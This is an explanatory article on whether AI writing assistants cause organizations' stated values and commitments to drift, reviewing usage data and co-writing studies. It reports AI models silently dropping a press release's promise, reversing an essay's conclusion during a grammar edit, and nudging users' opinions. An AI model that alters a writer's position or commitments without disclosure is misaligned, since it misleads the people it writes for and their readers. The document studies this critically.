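# AI co-writing and the drift of organizations' stated values

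## What organizations' stated values are and how AI enters the drafting

An organization's stated values are what it publicly says it stands for. Some appear in a company's value statement or a charity's mission, but most appear in ordinary writing such as press releases, annual reports, letters to donors and newspaper editorials. Companies, public bodies, charities and newspapers now do much of this writing with AI systems that suggest, draft or revise the wording while a person keeps the final say. Researchers call this co-writing. It raises the question of whether organizations' stated positions are changing along with their drafting methods, and whether their staff's beliefs and, in time, the commitments people attribute to them are changing too.

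An implied commitment is a position or promise that a reader would reasonably infer from a text, even if the organization does not declare it as a value. For example, if a water company tells customers that an engineer will come within two days, they will expect it to keep that promise even though the message doesn't mention values.

Drift is a gradual change in an organization's stated values or implied commitments that nobody there decided to make. If a board votes to soften its position, the change is not drift, no matter how much AI was used to write the announcement.

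### A statement before and after an edit

Suppose (the case is invented) that a city council plans to close a night shelter, and that a housing charity's press officer writes this:

> We oppose the council's plan to close the Northgate night shelter. We will keep our own thirty beds open every night until the end of March, whatever the council decides.

The officer asks an AI assistant to make the statement more professional, and gets back:

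> We are deeply concerned about proposed changes to night shelter provision in our city. We remain committed to working with partners so that everyone has a safe place to sleep.

The tone has gone from blunt to formal, as the officer asked. The stance, meaning the side a text takes on a question and how strongly, is weaker. Opposition has become concern, and a councillor who favours the closure could sign the new version without much discomfort. The statement is also less specific. It no longer gives the shelter's name, the number of beds or the date, and "close" has become "changes". The charity's promise, which anyone could have checked on a cold night in February, has become an aspiration that nobody could ever show it had broken.

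These features can change independently. The officer could have had a politer text that kept the promise, for instance one that expressed regret about the council's plan and then repeated the sentence about thirty beds. Only the second version includes the belief that everyone should have a safe place to sleep, so a researcher who counted value words in the charity's press releases would score it higher than the first, even though it dropped a commitment.

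Cautious lawyers and press officers made edits like this long before language models existed. The new wording about the beds reflects a decision if the charity's director read both versions and chose the vaguer one because the money might run out in February, but not if the officer glanced at the result, thought it read well and sent it out. Even then, a single release is only a step towards drift, which would require the same kind of slip across many texts, until the charity's public record no longer contained promises it used to make.

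### Why a language model has defaults

The assistant dropped the thirty beds without being told to. A language model produces text by computing a probability for each possible next word, and it first learned those probabilities from an enormous body of existing writing. That writing presumably includes many organizations that "remain committed to working with partners" and nothing about thirty beds at Northgate. When a request leaves the wording open, the model tends to use the common phrase.

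The way a system picks words can exaggerate this. If 60% of writers in the officer's position would write "concerned" and 40% would write "opposed", a system that always picks the most likely word writes "concerned" every time. Many systems instead choose with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature (T). The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 keeps the 60 to 40 split, while 0.5 raises the share of "concerned" to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. Majority bias is a model's tendency to offer the most common view or framing more often than writers themselves do.

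Training on human preferences also influences how a model writes. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. If these people mostly like answers that sound courteous and balanced, the model will tend to write that way in general, even when a charity has good reason to be one-sided.

Drafts also depend on instructions from the operator, which is whoever sets the model up for use, such as the firm that sells the writing tool or the employer that installs it. The operator can attach standing instructions to every request, often without the writer seeing them. An instruction to keep a neutral, professional tone is sensible for office email, but it would also push the Northgate statement in the direction it went. An employer could instead use standing instructions to protect its positions, by supplying those positions to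 the model and telling it never to remove a number or a date. A precise request, such as "Correct the spelling and change nothing else", can largely override the model's defaults.

### How AI gets into a draft

AI enters drafting least conspicuously through inline suggestions, which continue the sentence at the cursor and which the writer may accept or ignore. The officer types "We", and "are concerned about" appears in grey before the officer has chosen a verb. Each suggestion is small, but it appears while the writer is still working out what to say.

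Drafting from notes works on a larger scale, because the writer supplies a few bullet points and the model returns a whole text. The notes leave a lot open, such as how strongly to object, which reason to put first, and whether to promise anything, and the model fills these gaps from its defaults. The writer then edits a text that already contains a position.

When AI revises a finished text, the writer has already put a position into words, and the risk is that the revision will drop part of it. Comparing two fluent versions line by line is tedious, so a writer can easily miss a deleted promise unless the software marks the changes.

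In practice, organizations mix these. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 AI and technology specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organizations, held between March and May 2025. Six of them used AI for outreach, including social media posts, donor updates and external reports, and in every case the AI wrote a first draft that staff then adapted. One, the innovation lead of an international NGO in India, valued the "uniformity of voice across platforms and languages". Another described considerable editing afterwards in multilingual policy work to prevent misinterpretation. So staff do catch problems, at least in tone and terminology. It is harder to tell from interviews whether they also notice when a draft weakens the organization's position, and most of these interviewees run technology programmes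 rather than press offices.

### How much workplace AI use is writing

Writing is the most common use of AI at work. According to Gallup, 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, and 51% of those users wrote or edited with it, slightly ahead of search and research at 49%. That means a little over a quarter of all US workers used AI to write or edit at work.

Companies' usage logs also show that AI is widely used for writing. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, from mid-2026, lists writing as the most common use of ChatGPT among business customers. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations, each six months after it had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. In a given week, more than half of active users did documentation or technical writing. Marketing and communications staff, who write much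 of what an organization publishes, sent more messages than the average active user in their own firm. Early-career workers sent about eight or nine more a week than that average, and executives sent fewer. Message counts do not show who wrote which document, but if drafts go to senior staff for approval, these counts suggest that AI often enters at junior levels, before anyone with the authority to commit the organization has read the draft.

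Much of this use starts from text that already exists. For *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 175,274 prompts sent to M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistant, during one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter asked for edits to existing text. In every occupational group, requests to refine content outnumbered requests to generate it, in most groups by two or three to one.

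| Occupational group | Refining content (share of prompts) | Generating content (share of prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and advertising | 35% | 15% |
| Government and public administration | 34% | 13% |
| Legal and compliance | 32% | 10% |
| Human resources and administration | 31% | 12% |
| Content creation and journalism | 31% | 11% |
| Software development and IT | 17% | 7% |

In a separate sample, Counts and colleagues found that refinement rose from under 22% of prompts to 28.5% between June and September 2025, while generation stayed flat. ChatGPT use shows a similar balance. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) cites *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), an analysis of more than a million conversations. In that analysis, writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to existing text.

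Surveys put editing and drafting closer together. Pew Research Center (2025) found that among US workers who had used chatbots at work, 52% had edited written content with them and 47% had drafted it. The gap between surveys and logs probably comes from what each one counts. Someone who has a model draft one report and then asks for six rounds of changes appears once under each heading in a survey, but as one draft and six revisions in a log. Some of those revisions will be to text the model has just written, so the logs may overstate how often people use AI to revise text that a person had finished. The Microsoft data may also understate it, because the sample covers only the chat window and leaves out AI that people use directly inside a document, where a good deal of rewriting presumably happens.

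Writing's lead may be shrinking as people find other uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that creating written and visual materials was still the leading work use on consumer plans, but had declined over time. In OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, writing still comes up more often in work messages than in others. Among business customers, the growth is in agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with less supervision. Nearly three-quarters of the messages people send to agents concern coding or operating software systems. A smaller share need not mean less writing, though, because total output is growing so fast. Chatterji and colleagues found that the volume of text and code ChatGPT Enterprise customers generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026.

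UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026), based on 807 responses, says that 79% of UK charities now use AI routinely. That figure may be high, because charities that answer a survey about digital skills are probably keener on technology than the rest. *Bridging the gap*, an account of the same survey by the accountancy body ICAEW, adds that 51% have no formal AI policy and that staff often use the tools informally. The missing policies matter more for stated values, because wording can change without anyone deciding to change it when there are no rules for using AI in drafting.

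These figures describe workplace writing in general, including email and internal documents. They don't measure the share of published text that organizations write with AI, which is harder to estimate.

### Text, belief and commitment

Drift could happen in the text, the writer's beliefs or the institution's commitments, and each needs different evidence. Comparing the two versions is enough to detect drift in the charity's text. To detect drift in the press officer's beliefs, someone has to ask the officer what they now think about the closure, apart from what the statement says. Drift in the charity's commitments would show in whether the budget still pays for thirty beds, whether the beds are open in February, and what donors, the council and the trustees believe the charity has committed to do.

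Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. An officer can send out the softened statement and stay as angry about the closure as before, so a researcher who shows that AI edits weaken a thousand statements has not yet shown that the writers' beliefs changed. Staff can also change their beliefs without the institution changing its commitments, because managers, lawyers and trustees have a say in those commitments and any of them may restore the promise. The charity may also publish the vague statement and keep every bed open, since organizations' conduct often does not follow their public statements, which sociologists call decoupling.

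The institution could change even if none of its writers change their views. For example, five press officers might all privately oppose the closure but accept the softer wording over several years. A new director who reads the file would find no sign that the charity had ever opposed anything, and might plan the next budget on that basis. Experiments on individual writers would miss this change.

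Research on texts and beliefs usually reports its results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate their support for the closure on a seven-point scale, and those who wrote with an assistant that favours it average 4.3 while those who wrote alone average 4.0. If the standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the assisted group scores above the unassisted group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A d of 0.5 means about 69% do. In one experiment, Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool, then tested everyone without it. Those who had practised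 with the tool wrote better letters, with a d of 0.38, which would put about 65% of them above the other group's average.

Because d depends on the spread as well as the difference, the same shift of 0.3 points gives a larger d among people who mostly agree than among people who are far apart. Comparisons between levels need care for the same reason. If an experiment finds a d of 0.5 for the position in people's essays and 0.2 for their own opinions afterwards, we can't conclude that two-fifths of the change in the text passed into the writers' beliefs, because each d is relative to the spread of its own scale.

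## Three views of what AI drafting does to an institution's positions

People who agree that the assistant rewrote the Northgate statement can still disagree about what this did to the charity. On the drift view, a charity that keeps publishing softer statements will end up with softer positions. On the expression view, the charity believes what it always believed and now says so in more conventional language. On the loose-talk view, press statements never had much to do with what charities do, so there is little reason to read them so closely.

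### The drift view

The drift view needs four things to be true:

1. Writing assistants produce some positions more often than others, whether or not anyone intended this.
2. People who write with them take up some of those positions without noticing, in their text and perhaps in their beliefs.
3. Institutions publish what these people write, so changes in the drafts become changes in the institution's stated positions.
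4. Many writers use the same few models, so the changes add up instead of cancelling out.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, use the term latent persuasion for the influence an assistant has by making some opinions easier to express than others. They start from research on defaults, which shows that people tend to take the easiest option. Users can't see which opinions a model favours the way a shopper can see a pre-ticked box, and the model's developers may not know either. Unlike ordinary persuasion, latent persuasion can happen without anyone intending it.

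Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell and one of Jakesch's co-authors, gave one reason why writers might not notice an assistant's influence in a 2023 article on AIhub. Co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", he said, because writers feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people, conducted while replaying each person's writing session, and on logs from 1,291 sessions with an assistant that the researchers had set up to take one side. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they wanted to say, so the writers began judging the assistant's ideas instead of producing their own. Topics the assistant suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that the writer had accepted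 directly. A press officer could therefore reject every suggestion about "working with partners" and still write a paragraph about partners. The writers in the study felt in full control throughout because they could always change the text.

The claim about beliefs rests on experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, and by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in which writers' survey answers moved towards the views of an opinionated assistant. Jakesch and colleagues consider three explanations: the assistant may supply new arguments, writers may defer to it because it seems expert, or writing a sentence may itself change the writer's mind, since people partly infer what they think from what they have said. They doubt that new arguments explain everything, because the influence was there from the first sentence and did not build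 up. If the third explanation is right, it should worry organizations whose staff write the official position every day. But the effect may be weaker at work than in an experiment about personal opinions, because a press officer can always attribute what they wrote to the job.

The step from writers to institutions has the least evidence behind it. The best attempt is by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They had found that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar, and they wondered whether professionals would be more careful. So they examined the 2026 peer reviews for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference forbade AI-written reviews, and senior colleagues could see each reviewer's name, but an AI-text detector still classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. For papers with one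 human review and one AI review, the average score was 4.43 from the AI reviews and 4.13 from the human ones. The AI reviews also focused less on clarity and relevance, and more on reproducibility and scalability. A conference's standards are in practice whatever its reviewers apply, so on this evidence ICLR's standards may have changed without anyone deciding that they should.

That is close to what the drift view predicts, but it isn't conclusive. Reviewers who hand the work to a model may already be more hurried or more lenient than others. Reviewers also work alone, while at least one other person usually sees a charity's statement before it goes out.

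Jakesch and colleagues point out that their participants used the assistant once, whereas millions of people use the same models regularly, other people read what they write, and later models are trained on it. At that scale, even a weak preference could matter. The researchers also describe the shift in their participants' views as likely transient and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. The effect on beliefs therefore depends a lot on whether the influence of one exposure fades before the next. Published text doesn't fade in this way, and the softened Northgate statement will still be on the charity's website next year.

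### The expression view

Defenders of the expression view argue that wording and positions can vary independently. Two charities can, for example, use the same phrases to take opposite sides. They also argue that people leave the model only the choices they don't care about, and read the result before using it. If all this is true, a text that the writer has approved expresses what the writer meant, and similar prose is not evidence of similar positions.

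Burtch (2026) makes the central argument in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*. Studying programming contests, he found that entrants' code had become more alike on the surface while their approaches to the problem stayed as varied as before. His explanation is that programmers tell the assistant which method to use and leave it the routine details, so only those details converge on the model's defaults. Similarly, a press officer who tells the assistant "we oppose the closure and will keep thirty beds open" should get a statement that sounds like other charities' but takes this charity's position. Some of the evidence for the drift view also fits this argument. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who used AI only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people who had no AI.

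Burtch himself limits the argument. Contests reward entrants for being different, and he expects ideas to converge more in routine work, where nobody gains by standing out, and wherever people trust the model's judgement over their own. Much institutional writing is routine. People also leave things unspecified for reasons other than indifference. The Northgate officer cared about the thirty beds but didn't expect a request for a more professional tone to put them at risk.

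*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that ideas survive rewriting: models kept the core content of texts while making their style more uniform. But Sourati and colleagues regard the loss of variety as alarming. In their tests, software that guesses an author's politics was more likely to mistake Republicans for Democrats after models had rewritten their texts. If readers also infer positions from style, a change of style alone could alter what a text implies.

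The evidence that writers endorse the result comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). UK adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. They then received an AI-written paragraph, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those, or about a third of all cases, they said it better reflected their opinion. Convenience is an unlikely reason for this preference, because they had already written their own paragraph.

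But readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted judged the AI-assisted writers' opinions to be about 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they did not want this. A defender could reply that clumsy paragraphs hide strong opinions and that the AI versions revealed them. Comparing the readers' guesses with the ratings the writers gave before seeing any AI text would test this.

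Burtch cites *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) in support of his view. In a trial with 1,053 first-year students, run partly by OpenAI researchers, access to ChatGPT left the diversity of ideas in students' business recommendations largely unchanged but brought the recommendations closer to what experts proposed. Unchanged diversity therefore doesn't show that positions stayed the same. If every charity's opposition weakened by the same amount, the charities would differ from one another as much as before.

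### The loose-talk view

None of these researchers defends the loose-talk view, which draws more on everyday experience of official language than on studies of AI. Its first premise is that institutions wrote formulaic prose long before they had language models. Sourati and colleagues made a similar assumption when choosing their data. They wanted texts by individuals rather than organizations, and they picked a network of local news sites because its contributors, unlike those at larger outlets, didn't have to follow a single house standard.

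If that is right, the proper comparison for the AI version is the statement the charity would have published after its lawyer and head of communications had reviewed the officer's blunt first draft, not the draft itself. That statement might have read much like the AI version.

The sceptic also argues that the wording of official statements doesn't determine what an institution does. Whether thirty beds are open in February depends on money, staff, the lease and funders' terms. On this view, readers know this and discount official language accordingly. A donor who has seen fifty organizations declare themselves "deeply concerned" learns little from the fifty-first. If the wording neither guides the institution's conduct nor informs readers, it can change a great deal while the institution stays the same.

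Röttger and colleagues accept part of this. They say even widespread distortion might matter little in practice if AI changed only how readers saw writers. But in their follow-up tests, readers also trusted AI-assisted writers more, and AI writing persuaded them more when it distorted more. The texts in those tests were private citizens' opinions on politics, though, and people may well be warier of a press release.

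The view is most convincing about mission statements and expressions of concern, and much less convincing about a sentence like the one promising thirty beds, which is specific enough for the council to plan around. It also fits large organizations better than small ones. In a charity with one press officer and no lawyer, the blunt draft might well have gone out unchanged, and AI may be introducing the formulas that the sceptic assumes were already there.

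### Five questions that divide them

More than one of these views could be right about the same charity. AI might soften the charity's statements, and even its staff's beliefs, while it keeps every bed open. The drift view would then be right about the writers and the loose-talk view about the institution. Five questions help to tell the views apart.

One test of these views is whether AI editing changes a text's position. If models asked to polish a text reliably preserve its stance and promises, the drift view loses its simplest explanation of how drift gets into published statements. If they often change them, the expression view is wrong about editing. The direction of the changes also matters, because if the same kind of text shifted in different directions on different occasions, that would be error rather than drift. Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on AI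 wrote more neutral essays, while Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme, but these were different tasks. The loose-talk view is compatible with any of these results.

If drafting with AI changes writers' beliefs, and the change lasts, the expression view is hard to defend, because AI would be changing the ideas as well as the wording. The loose-talk view would be harder to defend too, since staff also run services and set budgets, and their changed beliefs could affect the institution's conduct even if nobody read its press releases. If writers' beliefs don't change, drift would have to happen through the text alone, with staff letting through softer wording that they privately disagree with.

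If charities that used to disagree start taking similar positions after adopting AI, that counts against the expression view, which allows for similar phrasing but not similar positions. It also counts against the sceptic's claim that official language already had little variety. If each organization's positions move in a different direction, or don't move at all, the drift view's claim about scale is wrong, although a single organization could still drift.

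The drift view fails at its third step if editors and managers routinely put dropped positions back. The most informative test would be to show people exactly what the AI changed. If they then restore the old wording, their earlier approval wasn't the informed endorsement that the expression view takes it to be. If they keep the change, they have chosen it, and it is no longer drift. General warnings are a weaker test because telling writers that AI tends to exaggerate doesn't show them which sentence to check. In Röttger and colleagues' study, such warnings made no reliable difference to how often writers edited or preferred the AI text.

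The three views can be tested partly by whether an institution's wording binds it. The loose-talk view is wrong if donors, courts or regulators hold institutions to their wording, or if staff plan from it. If institutions act the same way whatever the wording, the drift view may still be right about what they say, but it would be wrong about what they are committed to. The expression view could be right either way, though if wording does bind, losing even an occasional promise has serious consequences.

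## Whether AI drafting and editing change the position a text states

AI changes the position in a text most when the writer has left it open, and least when the writer has already stated it and asks only for corrections. But even narrow edits occasionally reverse a conclusion, and broader edits often change how strongly a text argues or how precise its claims are. Most of the evidence comes from people writing about their own opinions and experiences, and very little from staff writing for an organization.

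### Writing from an open question

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly or not at all. These participants estimated that it had written less than 40% of their essay, and the chat transcripts supported their estimates. The other 27 were heavy users, who had the model generate much of the text.

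Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then sorted the essays into for, against and neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people without AI. This relative increase is the "nearly 70%" in the paper's summary. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups are small. For example, if 18 of the 45 people without AI (40%) and 18 of the 27 heavy users (67%) had written neutral essays, the relative increase would be 67%. One more neutral essay among the heavy users would raise it to 76%, and one fewer would lower it to 57%.

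A bigger problem is that participants chose how much to use the model, as Abdulhai and colleagues explain. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and they might have written something neutral anyway. Only the split into groups of 45 and 55 participants was random, so a fair test would compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other. That comparison would probably show a smaller difference, because the light users' essays resembled those of people without AI.

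The transcripts suggest how a model could make an essay more neutral. One light user asked how money leads to happiness, which assumes that it does. The model replied that the relationship was "complex and multifaceted", listed several benefits of money, and finished with reasons for doubt. This participant used the benefits and still argued that money can make people happy. Someone who pasted in the whole answer would have submitted a much more balanced essay.

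### Revising an essay that takes a side

In their revision study, Abdulhai and colleagues chose the models' instructions themselves, so that writers' choices could not distort the comparison. They used 86 essays that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars in the style of a newspaper opinion piece. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of instruction: a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar correction, an expansion, and a request to finish the essay from its opening. This let them compare each model's revision with the student's own revision in response to the same comments.

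The researchers compared the essays' meaning using embeddings, lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in many different directions. The models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction, away from anything the students had written.

In one example, a student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not yet outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. The revision kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed from the reason given. It also removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The two versions use many of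 the same words in much the same order, so a tired author could easily approve the new one.

This is less alarming than it looks for anyone who uses AI to correct grammar, because the models in the main analysis also had the expert's comments, which dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording. When Abdulhai and colleagues left the comments out, the shift from grammar edits fell by about two-thirds, from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini.

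The "minimal" instruction also allowed more than minimal edits, because it asked the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. With a different embedding system and no expert comments, this prompt shifted the essays by 0.35 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.04 and 0.05 for the grammar prompt. So models asked only to fix the grammar mostly do just that, and the large shifts come from requests that let them rewrite. The housing charity's press officer gave the assistant a lot of room to rewrite by asking for a more professional tone.

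Embedding distances also can't show whether a text still takes the same side. Reversing a comparison may barely change an essay's embedding, while putting the essay into more formal prose may change it a lot without altering the position. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models often changed the students' conclusions, usually in favour of self-driving cars, but they base this on a qualitative reading of the essays. Not all their examples shift in that direction. GPT-5 mini cut most of the case against the cars from an introduction that had set out both sides before favouring them, and called further investment the responsible course. Gemini, asked to expand a chatty introduction about Google's cars, added a sentence about their "complex dual potential".

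### Writing from a stated opinion

Röttger and colleagues studied what happens when the model is given the writer's opinion. In their main study, run in June and July 2025, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions from a pool of 100. The researchers randomly chose how much of each opinion to pass to the model: the writer's rating alone, the reasons as bullet points, or the full paragraph with a request to improve or rewrite it. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o.

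Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually changing a few words. A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the human and AI-assisted paragraphs on 29 attributes of the text and its author. The main comparison left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would presumably not have sent the AI version.

AI assistance shifted all 29 attributes. Besides making writers seem more extreme, it made them seem 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 more optimistic and 3.7 less angry on 100-point scales. With the same shifts, a campaigning charity's statements would sound both firmer and more cheerful, which differs from the change in the Northgate example. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed especially unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than three. This made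 it harder for readers to tell hesitant writers from confident ones.

The more of their own wording writers supplied, the less AI changed how they came across. Across the 20 attributes with 100-point scales, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating and 10.2 when it had bullet points. It fell to 6.0 when the model improved the writer's full paragraph and 4.8 when the model rewrote that paragraph. Bullet points barely reduced the shift, even though they contained the writer's reasons, which suggests that much of a reader's impression depends on wording that notes leave out. But the average includes clarity and informativeness, so part of the shift is the improvement that people want from a writing assistant.

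Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves on the same questions. This helps to test whether AI reveals strong opinions that clumsy paragraphs hide. On the whole, AI assistance made the readers' impressions less accurate, even though many writers said that the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better.

### Why one study found neutrality and the other found stronger opinions

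The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the models were given different amounts of information about the writer's position. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the model always had the writer's opinion, even if only as a number. That settled the side but left the strength of the argument to the model, and a fluent, well-organized argument sounds firmer than most people's own attempts. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, participants could ask for an essay about money and happiness without saying what they thought. The model then had to choose a side or cover both, and covering both is a common default.

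The topics also differed. Röttger and colleagues used specific policies, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, which people can support or oppose. People asked whether money leads to happiness can easily answer "up to a point". One participant who wrote without AI argued that money makes people happier when it pays for food, housing and medical care, but not when they use it to soothe their insecurities. This is a definite opinion, but a system that sorts essays into for, against and neutral could easily label it neutral.

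The two studies also measured different things, so their results are less contradictory than they look. Abdulhai and colleagues had an AI model classify the position in each essay, and they compared essays by different people. Röttger and colleagues had British readers judge how strongly the writer seemed to feel, and they compared two texts from the same writer. An essay that says "it depends" in a very assured tone could be classified as neutral in the first study and also make its author seem more confident to readers in the second.

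Differences between the models probably explain less, because Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT come from three companies and shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on almost every attribute. But GPT-4o-mini was not one of the three, so it may be more inclined to neutrality than they are. An experiment could settle this by giving several models the same question and randomly varying whether they are told the writer's view.

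If this explanation is right, the same assistant could weaken one of the charity's statements and strengthen another, depending on the request. If an officer asks for "a statement about the council's plans for the Northgate shelter" without mentioning that the charity opposes the closure, the model may produce something the council could have written. Mentioning the charity's opposition makes a firm statement more likely, perhaps firmer than the trustees would like. These changes would be predictable, as the drift view requires, but whether they added up in one direction would depend on how staff usually phrase their requests.

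None of these participants was writing for an employer. A press officer normally knows the official position and expects a colleague to check the text, which should make it harder for a model to change the side a statement takes. These safeguards may do less to prevent a model from making the statement stronger or weaker, since official positions seldom specify how confident a sentence should sound.

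### The loss of personal voice

People notice when a text no longer sounds like them. In the essay experiment, heavy AI users rated their essays as much less in their own voice than people without AI did (d of about 1.4, a very large effect, calculated from the reported test result). They also rated their essays as less creative (d of about 0.5), yet they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs. If employees react the same way, an organization can't rely on staff dissatisfaction as a sign that its writing has changed.

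Newer models also change the voice of a text, and asking them not to only partly prevents this. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three different instructions: improve the story while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or just rewrite it. He measured 13 features of style, such as word length, contractions and the use of "I". When he asked the models to improve the stories, each of the 13 features moved in the same direction across all three models. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while the vocabulary became more varied and the words longer.

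The average effect size (d) across the 13 features was 1.11 when models were simply asked to improve a story and 0.76 when they were asked to preserve the author's voice. That is about a third lower, but still well above a medium effect. The instruction to preserve voice was better at preventing additions, such as emotional words, than removals, and it did little to protect first-person pronouns.

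These changes don't necessarily affect what a text argues. When one of van Nuenen's writers described a break-up, GPT-5.4 turned "We'd been friends" into "We had been friends" and kept the events the same. But van Nuenen also found fewer words such as "because" and "therefore", and more abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization". This could matter more in official writing, where readers want to know who will do something and why. If a model changed "We will keep the beds open because the council has no other provision" to "Continued provision remains a priority in the current situation", the statement would no longer say who will provide anything or give a reason that the council could dispute. Van Nuenen studied personal stories, so it is still unclear whether models change official statements in this way.

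### How much of the content survives

The best evidence that AI preserves what people write comes from Sourati and colleagues. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT, as well as other collections, including local news and texts from the US Congress. They then used embeddings to score how similar each rewritten text was to its original, with 1 as the highest possible score. Of these scores, 87% were above 0.95, but variation in the complexity of the writing fell by between 21% and 50%, depending on the texts and the model.

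The same loss of variety appears in published writing, though the cause is less certain. Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and articles from Patch, a network of local news sites. In all three, the writing became less varied in complexity after ChatGPT's release. On Reddit and in the abstracts, increases in the share of AI-written text helped to predict later falls in variation. At Patch they did not, and the researchers suggest that editors may have protected the variety of its articles. But the Patch data ended in November 2023, only a year after ChatGPT came out, so a real link could easily have gone undetected. The study measured how the texts were written, so it doesn't show whether Patch's contributors changed what they said.

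Van Nuenen's rewrites also stayed close to their originals, with average similarity scores between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for randomly paired texts. The two sets of scores come from different embedding systems, so they don't show that newer models preserve less. Both show that a polished text is nearly always recognizable as a version of the original. This supports the expression view for a text's subject and main events, but supports it less for positions, because two texts can share a subject and most of their words while only one makes a promise.

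AI editing can remove detail from a text while keeping its general meaning. In a sample story from Sourati and colleagues, the narrator is a prisoner whose wrists and ankles are tied to a wooden chair with leather bindings. When GPT-3.5 made the passage more concise, it wrote only that straps bound the narrator to a chair. The prisoner is still tied up and still struggling, so the story has lost little. If a charity asked for a more concise statement, the edit might remove the mention of its thirty beds in the same way, and that would matter much more.

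### Small changes to a claim

A single word can change what a text commits its author to. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) gives the example of an edit that changes the description of a mineral sample from "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true figure is 1.49%, the edit makes a correct description wrong. Changing "may" to "will" or "some" to "all" has a similar effect, because the new sentence rules out cases that the old one allowed.

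Kaliutau tested whether AI models would catch such changes when checking a rewrite. He planted one in each of 80 passages and asked four models whether the edited passage preserved the original meaning. In one condition, the planted change was the only change. In another, a model had also reworded everything around the altered sentence but left that sentence unchanged. The table gives the number of passages each model wrongly approved, out of those for which it returned a usable answer.

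| Model doing the check | Planted change only | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded text, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

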